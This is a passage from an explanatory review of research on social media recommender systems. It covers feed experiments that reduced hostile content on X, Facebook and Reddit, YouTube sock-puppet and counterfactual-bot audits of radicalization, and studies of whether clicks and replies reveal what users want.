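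People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 4.1. People who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder, with a range from 0.2 to 4.8. When asked about their emotions partway through the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. The survey after the study showed no lasting effect on emotions. Three-quarters of participants had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

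According to Piccardi and colleagues, their results differ from Meta's null results because a chronological feed changes many things a little, while their extension changed the one kind of content most likely to cause hostility. This fits earlier evidence from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in which Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents right after reading tweets selected by the ranking than after reading tweets from the chronological timeline.

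The result shows that hostile posts affect readers and that a company could reduce the effect by ranking those posts lower. It does not show that X's ranking had made people more hostile, because the researchers compared X's feed with the same feed after removing nearly all hostile posts from view, and some of those posts would also have appeared in a chronological feed.

### Five alternatives over six months

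The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025, applied the same technique to Facebook, Reddit and X. It tested five alternatives, two of which used software that rates the tone of a text. The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the second also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The fourth added posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

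Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. Empathy for opponents, support for political violence, news knowledge and well-being did not change significantly.

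Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and the fall in polarization was significant at the 5% level. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, although they are not fully independent because they share a control group. Piccardi and colleagues had also found an effect of similar size.

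Two of the five versions had a significant effect on their own. The one that added news led to a fall of 0.044 standard deviations, and the one that moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down led to a fall of 0.042. The version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect on its own, but the researchers could not show that it worked less well than the version that also moved outrage down.

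Both teams compared their effects with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 degrees a year. At that rate, their experiment reversed about two and a half years of growth, and Piccardi and colleagues put their own effect at about three years. The comparison shows how large the effects were but could mislead readers about how long they last. The national trend has built up over decades, whereas Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurement a day after a one-week change. Stray and colleagues' longer study makes it more plausible that an effect lasts as long as the changed ranking stays in place. They also cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization shifted thermometer ratings by 5.4 degrees on average, though most of those methods were one-off exercises that would be hard to repeat with millions of people.

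### What the alternatives cost

The experiments give little support to the argument that a company had no workable alternative because less hostile feeds would drive users away. However, they do not rule out that the alternatives have drawbacks.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but their study was too small to rule out a modest drop in engagement. For example, people shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. In a larger study, a difference of that size might have been statistically significant.

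The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did detect changes in use. Each day, participants spent about 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, quotes Stray as saying that the team does not know why. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternative feeds a relief. If so, X's ranking was not even maximizing the time people spent on the platform.

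Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, perhaps because these came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Moving outrage down and constructive posts up reduced polarization without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five on these measures.

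Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, which allowed researchers to control the entire ranking. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a study in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do, and another showed them in chronological order. The third reduced the influence of the small number of extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour.

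Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. They also overestimated how much the people in their network disliked the other party. A third feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

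Because Brady and colleagues wrote all three rankings, no hidden change by a company could have affected the comparison. But Bluesky's users lean left, and a feed that imitates X's or Facebook's lacks the years of data and adjustment behind the originals. Enjoyment and time spent are also imperfect measures of how much a change would cost a company funded by advertising.

### What stays the same in a small experiment

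All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms that millions use. Someone deciding whether a platform should adopt a new ranking needs to know what would happen if everyone had it, which may be quite different from what the experiments found. One reason is interference, the statistical term for one person's assigned version affecting another person's outcome.

The trained model is one source of interference. A platform normally serves both arms of an experiment with the same model and trains it on everyone's clicks. If people in one arm begin to click on different things, the model can change what it recommends in the other arm too. For instance, in the campaign that used celebrities to encourage people to go to bed, clicks from the group that saw the boosted videos could have led a shared model to recommend more celebrity videos to the comparison group.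 The measured increase in use would then have been smaller than the true increase.

A small trial can also fail to show what a shared model would learn from a new ranking. In the earlier example of posts A and B, cutting the reply weight from 5 to 4 left B in first place. If the company tries that cut on 1% of its users, the model still predicts a 6% chance of a reply to B, because nearly all its data comes from the other 99%. The change therefore appears useless. But if everyone got the lower weight, people might gradually lose the habit of replying to posts like B, and the true rate might fall to 4%. Once the model had learned this, B would score 0.05 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.21 and A would win with 0.24. The small trial would miss this effect because it holds the learned part of the system almost constant.

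A platform could reduce this problem by training a separate model for each arm on only that arm's data. Outsiders can't do this, because a browser extension rearranges posts that the platform's model has already chosen, and that model keeps learning from participants' clicks. Some of the effect that Piccardi and colleagues measured may therefore have come from X's model adapting to those clicks.

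Other people's behaviour also stays almost the same in an experiment, since friends keep their usual feeds and publishers have no reason to adapt to a few thousand readers. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because less polarized users would share less divisive posts and creators would follow the new incentives. This is plausible, but some creators might instead learn to imitate the style the new ranking rewards. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* models this problem by varying the share of users an intervention covers, which outside researchers cannot do on a large live platform.

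The samples also limit the findings. The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, but most people use social media on phones. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect. Of the 17,095 people who installed its extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in all the groups, so the comparison is still fair, but people who keep a research tool for months may not be typical users. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

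### Dependence on the platforms

The Meta collaboration gave academics data they could not have collected themselves. According to Princeton SPIA, Meta agreed that it could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. These terms protected the findings from censorship but did not keep the ranking constant. Companies do not publicly register changes to their algorithms, and the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency changes remain unknown. Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company that knew it was under study could temporarily improve how it ranks posts to benefit its image.

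Independent studies are less vulnerable to this, but they still depend on what platforms offer. Gauthier and colleagues needed X to provide both feeds, and extensions need a website whose posts they can intercept. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a browser tool that displays posts chosen by the researchers inside Reddit's older interface. The tool intercepts participants' votes and comments before they reach Reddit, so the experiment cannot affect other users. But Reddit's ranking cannot learn from them either, so the tool cannot show how the ranking would have responded.

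## Separating the recommender from what users would have chosen

The feed experiments changed the ranking shown to real users. Researchers can instead leave a platform's ranking alone and replace the users with sock puppets, which are accounts whose every action the researchers control. Most of this research concerns YouTube. Critics say its recommendations lead viewers step by step towards extremist videos. The main difficulty is working out what those viewers would have watched anyway.

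### What a sock puppet can measure

A sock-puppet audit usually has two stages. First, each account builds a history, for example by watching a hundred conservative news videos. Then a program records what the platform recommends to the account, and often follows the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the next suggested video. If two large groups of accounts differ only in their histories, a difference in their recommendations must come from how the platform responds to those histories. The researchers also see everything the platform offers, including videos that a person would ignore.

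Researchers who audit YouTube with a program that always plays the next video don't learn what a person would have done with the same recommendations. The program doesn't select videos by preference, so it may end up playing very different videos from those a person with the same history would watch. The audit also doesn't show what that person would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

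### YouTube audits and real viewing

Some early audits of YouTube used accounts with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them. One found that about 5% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones, and the other found about 16%. Haroon and colleagues argued that such audits probably underestimate the problem, because YouTube tailors recommendations to what a viewer has already watched.

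In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political groups running from very left to very right. They scored each video's slant from −1 to +1 according to the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it. They then recorded each account's YouTube homepage and played up to 20 suggested videos in a row. They found that YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched an account's politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts, and very left for 58% of the very-left ones.

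There was much less evidence that the recommendations became more extreme. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. The 2022 preprint described the recommendations as "increasingly radical", but the published paper described the shift as too small to matter much. Very-right accounts received 37% more very-right videos at the twentieth step than at the start, but the trail started from a randomly chosen video, and the increase was already about 70% at the first step. This looks more like YouTube moving from a random video back to the account's known interests than a gradual shift towards extreme videos.

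The audit also counted recommendations for channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, a broad category that ranged from white nationalists and conspiracy theorists to socialists and religious conservatives. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. Even a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps would result in about 33% of accounts receiving at least one.

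In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied real viewers. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed alongside them. The researchers looked for two kinds of potentially harmful channel. "Alternative" channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and "extremist" channels include those of white supremacists. Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

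To count falls down a "rabbit hole", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, each on top of the ones before.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommended channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
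| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About half the views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube, only slightly more than for mainstream news videos.

These figures suggest that in late 2020 YouTube's recommendations rarely took uninterested people to extremist channels. They are less informative about how the regular viewers came to watch regularly. The last two conditions count a subscription as a sign that the viewer wanted the material, but a recommendation may have introduced the viewer to the channel. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on real viewers, makes the same objection. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and add that people susceptible to such material may have found it before the study began.

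### Recommendations that users turn down

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) proposed in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that both sets of findings could be true, because recommendations may lead to extreme videos if someone accepts them blindly, while most real users turn such videos down.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with 600 users, spread across the political spectrum, and 600 videos in five groups from far left to far right. Each user valued each video to a certain degree, and only a few users placed a high value on videos from the two extremes. The recommender had no information about politics. It offered each user 20 videos at a time, favouring those that the ten users with the most similar viewing histories had watched. Once the users had built up viewing histories, the researchers observed what happened to new users who chose videos in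 one of two ways.

Some newcomers picked at random from the 20 videos, much as a sock puppet might. Wherever they started, they saw more and more videos from both extremes. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. The other newcomers were more likely to pick videos they valued more. To judge whether the recommender had amplified a topic for them, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues worked out how often each user would have chosen it from the whole catalogue:

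$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the value of video $j$ to user $i$, $q$ is a topic and $C$ is the catalogue. If left-wing videos would have made up 25% of a user's choices without a recommender but make up 50% with one, the recommender has amplified them for that user. By this measure, the recommender reduced viewing of far-left and far-right videos on average.

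An example with invented numbers shows how much the two ways of choosing can differ. Suppose that 3 of 20 recommended videos are extreme and that a centrist user values each of them a tenth as much as any of the others. A sock puppet choosing at random picks an extreme video 15% of the time. The centrist picks one with probability (3 × 0.1) / (3 × 0.1 + 17), or about 1.7%. The recommender then records few views of extreme videos from such users and becomes less likely to offer them again.

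Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof. They show that one simple recommender, with one reasonable choice of settings, can produce both patterns, but not that YouTube works this way. The result depends on extreme videos being a minority taste, not on their politics, so it could also occur with another minority taste, such as videos about Japanese carpentry. The simulated users' tastes never change, so the model leaves out the possibility that most worries YouTube's critics, which is that recommendations change what users like.

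Chen and colleagues' data allow a partial check. When people were watching an extremist video, 54.3% of the recommendations they saw and 73.8% of those they followed led to alternative or extremist channels, so these viewers preferred such videos to the other recommendations. People watching mainstream news or other ordinary videos almost never followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, but their own restraint only partly explains this, because YouTube also rarely showed them one.

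### Bots that copy a real user

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. A counterfactual bot is a sock puppet that copies a real person's viewing history and then follows a fixed rule instead of that person's choices. Comparing it with a bot that keeps copying the person shows what difference the person's choices made.

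The histories came from a panel of American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers chose 125 histories of 120 videos each. Of these histories, 32 belonged to people who watched almost entirely centrist news. The other 93 came from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right, and the researchers divided them into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) consumers. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full sample, so a random selection would have contained too few to study.

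For each history, four bots with separate Google accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all of them. They then went different ways for another 60 videos:

- The control bot watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next.
- The "up next" bot always played the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot played one of the top 30 sidebar videos at random.
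- The "random homepage" bot played one of the top 15 homepage videos at random.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated this between two and three times per history on average, because YouTube does not always recommend the same videos to identical accounts. They gave every video a partisanship score based on its channel, with zero as neutral and positive scores for the right. The measure of the user's preference is then

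$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{control}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

where $y^{\text{control}}$ is the partisanship of what the control bot watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ that of what a rule-following bot watched. If the real person's videos average 0.12 and the up-next bot's average 0.05, the measured preference is 0.07. A negative result would mean that the recommendations led to more partisan videos than the person's own choices.

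For centrist users, the four bots watched similarly neutral videos. For far-right users, the rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the control bot did, and the gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right material. In a regression controlling for each history's mix of videos, the baseline gap was 0.016 for the random sidebar, 0.029 for up next and 0.047 for the random homepage, on a scale where a video counts as far-right if it scores above about 0.16. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06. The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos.

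The researchers obtained similar results for consumers of far-left videos, and for the heaviest far-right consumers when the bots also subscribed to those users' three favourite channels. They also examined people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession, because such bursts predict more partisan viewing later. Bots that had watched the same burst and then followed recommendations moved towards milder videos, so the later partisan viewing came from the people's own choices rather than from YouTube overreacting to the burst.

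A second experiment measured what the paper calls "forgetting", or how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots copied one of 44 far-right users for either 30 or 120 videos and then switched to copying a centrist. Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within roughly 30 videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 centrist ones.

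### What the comparison with bots leaves open

Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that since 2019 people's viewing on YouTube has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have, if anything, moderated it. The experiment is good evidence that letting YouTube choose every video would have given far-right users a milder selection than they watched. It is weaker evidence about what they would have watched without recommendations, because the people whose viewing the control bots copied were seeing YouTube's recommendations too.

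Suppose again that a user's videos average 0.12 and the up-next bot's average 0.05. The user may have reached those videos by picking the most partisan item from each list of recommendations. The effect of the recommendations on this user depends on the average for the videos the user would have chosen without them, which the experiment does not measure.

| Partisanship of the user's viewing without any recommendations | Effect of recommendations on the user | Measured preference |
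|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | +0.08 | 0.07 |

In the last row, the user would have watched fairly neutral videos if the lists had not existed. Both the user's taste and YouTube's supply are then but-for causes of the partisan viewing, although the bot comparison attributes the whole gap to taste. How often this happens is unknown. Many viewers reach extremist videos through outside links, which makes the first two rows more plausible for them. But in the forgetting experiment, bots that kept watching far-right videos kept receiving sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as before, so people with this taste had many partisan recommendations to choose from.

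A person's taste may also be partly a product of earlier recommendations. The 60 videos that the bots copied began at a random point in someone's viewing, possibly after years on YouTube. If recommendations made that person more partisan in 2018, the experiment's measure of preference includes that effect. Similarly, the experiment that switched off X's ranked feed missed the effect of accounts that people had already followed because of it. In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the feedback loop steadily narrowed what each user consumed, whether users relied on recommendations heavily or lightly. This supports the possibility but does not establish that it happened on YouTube. The results on forgetting don't rule it in or out, because they measure how quickly the software adapts, and a person may hold on to a belief for much longer. For the software to adapt, a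 real viewer would also have to watch about 30 moderate videos while the sidebar still offered far-right ones.

In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less of what it called borderline content, and said that this had halved the time people spent watching such content through recommendations. Chen and colleagues' data and the bot experiments both come from after the change, so they can't show that the critics were wrong about YouTube before 2019, and nobody can now rebuild the old system to find out. If the change worked as YouTube described, it is also evidence that the company's choices affected how much borderline content people watched.

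The measurements also have smaller limitations. The panel excluded phones, the bots watched each video for at most half as long as the real user had, and the main analysis dropped the 20% of videos that had no partisanship score. Averages can also hide rare events. A bot's 60 videos may be milder overall than the user's and still include one that introduces a viewer to a conspiracy theory.

Recommendations that depart from a person's apparent taste are not always an improvement. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared that it was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Sock puppet accounts that watched Kyrgyz cartoons received fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz than new accounts did. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. YouTube can't blame this pattern on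 a child's own viewing, because the accounts had watched Kyrgyz cartoons. It may have learned the pattern from other viewers, if people who watch Kyrgyz cartoons also watch many Russian ones, but the audit did not test this.

### Changing a user's age, gender or location

Researchers can copy only the histories they can obtain, and a copied history ties a person's behaviour to their age, gender and home. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues separated behaviour from these characteristics by using a language model to control how each account behaved.

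They wrote 14 personas, each with a political outlook, age, gender, race, education and location drawn from American survey and census data. Each persona was used for 80 accounts. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to decide, from the text of each post, whether an account would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. A persona's 80 accounts all had the same instructions, but the researchers varied the information available to X. Twenty accounts had profiles that matched the persona. Three other groups of 20 each differed from these in one detail: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the internet address.

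The quantity they wanted to estimate was

$$D_\pi = \bar{Y}_\pi(s_1) - \bar{Y}_\pi(s_0)$$

$s_0$ and $s_1$ are two values of a signal available to X, such as ages 25 and 55, and $\pi$ is how the persona behaves. $\bar{Y}_\pi(s)$ is the average of some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, over many accounts with that persona and signal. Because $\pi$ is the same in both terms, the result cannot come from younger and older users having different habits.

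The design fixes the rule an account follows, not its actual clicks. If X shows the "older" account slightly angrier posts on the first day, the same persona may like some of them, and X may then show it more posts like those. The measured effect of age includes everything that follows from that first difference. This measure suits a study of what happens to older users, but it does not isolate how much weight X's model places directly on age.

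Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Only 2 of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level. Accounts with an older stated age received somewhat more toxic posts from the ranking, and accounts in more urban places somewhat fewer polarizing ones. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. Among the estimates for individual personas, 26 of 252 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests also indicated that the effects differed between personas. X seems to have responded to these signals in opposite directions for different kinds of user, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. Gender may also have shown no average effect because X did not infer it from the display names.

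The differences by political outlook were larger. The table shows how much the ranked feed amplified each kind of post compared with the same accounts' chronological feed.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |

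X's ranking amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning personas. If X were simply giving people posts that agreed with them, it should have amplified left-leaning posts for the left-leaning personas, so shared politics does not explain the pattern. Engagement might. Left-leaning personas may have opened the replies to posts they disliked, or X may have relied on the clicks of millions of other users. The company may also have intervened, which an outside audit cannot confirm or exclude.

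GPT-4o also generated the accounts' behaviour, and it may react to political posts differently from a person. The model's likes helped to shape the ranked feeds, so this matters more for the table than for the comparisons of age, gender and location, where accounts with the same persona share the same bias. All the accounts were new and the audit covered 24 days around a presidential election, so long-standing users at quieter times may have had different feeds.

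### Whether "Not Interested" works on TikTok

If people's own choices explain most of what they see, choosing differently should change their feeds. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. TikTok's main feed relies heavily on how long people watch each video. Users can press a "Not Interested" button, but some have complained that it does nothing.

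Kaplan and colleagues cloned TikTok accounts by recording the messages that the app sent to the company's servers while one account watched videos, then sending matching messages on behalf of new accounts. In a check with four clones, their feeds contained about as many videos on the chosen topic as the original's. Cloning let the researchers give several accounts the same history and then have each respond differently.

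They first trained accounts to like cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, cooking and betting each filled 44.5% of the feed and fitness 38%, compared with 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for the other two on untrained accounts. In a test with cooking, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that pressed "Not Interested", which is close to the share on an untrained account. Compared with continued watching, pressing the button reduced cooking videos by 84.4%, while skipping reduced them by 47.5%. The accounts that pressed the button had watched each video first, so the button outweighed a strong sign of interest.

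Across 15 runs on the three topics, the button reduced the unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in 10 runs and about as much in the other five. Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. They call it a "relapse" if an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a clone that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. But any account that starts watching a topic will probably receive more of it. To show that TikTok had retained the old interest, the researchers would have needed to compare these accounts with ones that had never watched the topic before.

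The results show that TikTok's feed responds to an explicit refusal, at least from accounts that refuse every video on a topic for 200 videos. Real people are less consistent and have more than one interest, so the button may do less for them. They may also not know about it, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. A user who keeps receiving unwanted videos may therefore never have found the button that would have stopped them, and the designers chose where to put it.

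## Whether clicks show what users want

Recommender systems learn mostly from clicks, replies and viewing time, and less from direct requests such as pressing "Not Interested" on TikTok. A company accused of causing harm can cite this record to argue that users got what they asked for and are therefore the source of any harm. This argument assumes that clicks reveal what people want and that the system only follows the clicks. The experiment with counterfactual bots seems to support it, since far-right viewers chose more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations alone led to.

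Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do, and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Trusting behaviour more is sensible when someone is choosing a car, but less obviously right when someone is scrolling through posts.

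### Impulse and reflection

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. The company in their model wants to make users better off but can observe only their engagement.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose someone opens an app to read a friend's message, which is worth 10 points to them. After each item, there is a probability $p$ that impulse carries them on to another post. Each extra post costs them 1 point, because on reflection they would rather be doing something else. On average they see $p/(1-p)$ extra posts, so the value of a visit is

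$$V = 10 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Chance of continuing after each item | Extra posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −9 |

If the company makes its posts harder to resist, engagement rises and the user gets less out of each visit. At 0.95 the visits do more harm than good, and a user who thinks ahead will delete the app. In the published model, engagement also climbs steadily until people quit "cold turkey". That model also allows for changes that increase both engagement and well-being. In the simple version, for example, more interesting messages from friends might lead the user to open the app more often and benefit each time. Engagement would rise in either case, so the company could not tell from engagement alone whether it had helped the user.

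The model shows that clicks can mislead, but not how often they do. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to give in to the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Calling these impulsive choices mistakes would be too simple, since people did enjoy them.

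### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* contains a more direct test. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each one, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

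| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

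A difference of 0.47 standard deviations is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 68th. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content and got similar results, so the pattern does not depend on readers' judgments of how angry or partisan the tweets were.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. If time spent reflected what they wanted, they should have clearly preferred its tweets to those in the chronological timeline. They preferred them only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline's selection. The defence that engagement shows what users want is therefore weakest on politics, where critics also see much of the harm.

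Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and built the timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranked timeline, and readers felt happier. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings towards the two parties did not differ significantly from their feelings after the ranked timeline.

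Some of the demand for one-sided politics is therefore deliberate, which partly supports the defence. It also means that a company could give people exactly what they say they want and still divide them. When Milli and colleagues made the small change of breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer favoured the reader's own side.

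The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from political opponents. Participants were also younger than typical American Twitter users and more often Democrats. Some may have rejected angry tweets to seem reasonable, although they would then probably have asked for more tweets from the other side.

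### Likes and replies on X

Different kinds of engagement may give different evidence of what a person wants. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), the study of 715 X users whose feeds tended to amplify posts at odds with their stated values. They surveyed participants on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to score how strongly each post expressed them. They then calculated the correlation between each person's values and those in the posts, from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (a perfect match).

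The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the posts that X's ranking was more likely to amplify. To find out why, the researchers recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours.

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
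| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts amplified by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they replied to all kinds of posts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular argue with posts they dislike, and that X treats these replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but X at one time weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, if every other action counted as much as a like, replies would account for 0.068 × 27 / (0.068 × 27 + 0.932), or about 66%, of the weighted total.

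The evidence about replies is limited. The analysis of participants' engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions, about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their explanation experimentally. X could also have learned the pattern from other users, because the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'. The partisan gap itself is better established, as a second study found a correlation for amplified posts of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

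Stated values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read. Someone who cares about the environment may want to know what its opponents are saying, and may feel a duty to reply. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, but that platforms treat both as a desire for more. This more modest criticism holds even if some angry replies are worth writing.

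### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether rude or hostile posts keep people on a platform. Jiménez-Durán wrote in ProMarket that 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension for six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid any post or comment that software predicted at least two in ten people would find toxic.

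People who saw fewer toxic posts used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9% less time a day and clicked on fewer adverts. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. A company that judged posts only by time spent would conclude that users wanted the toxic ones.

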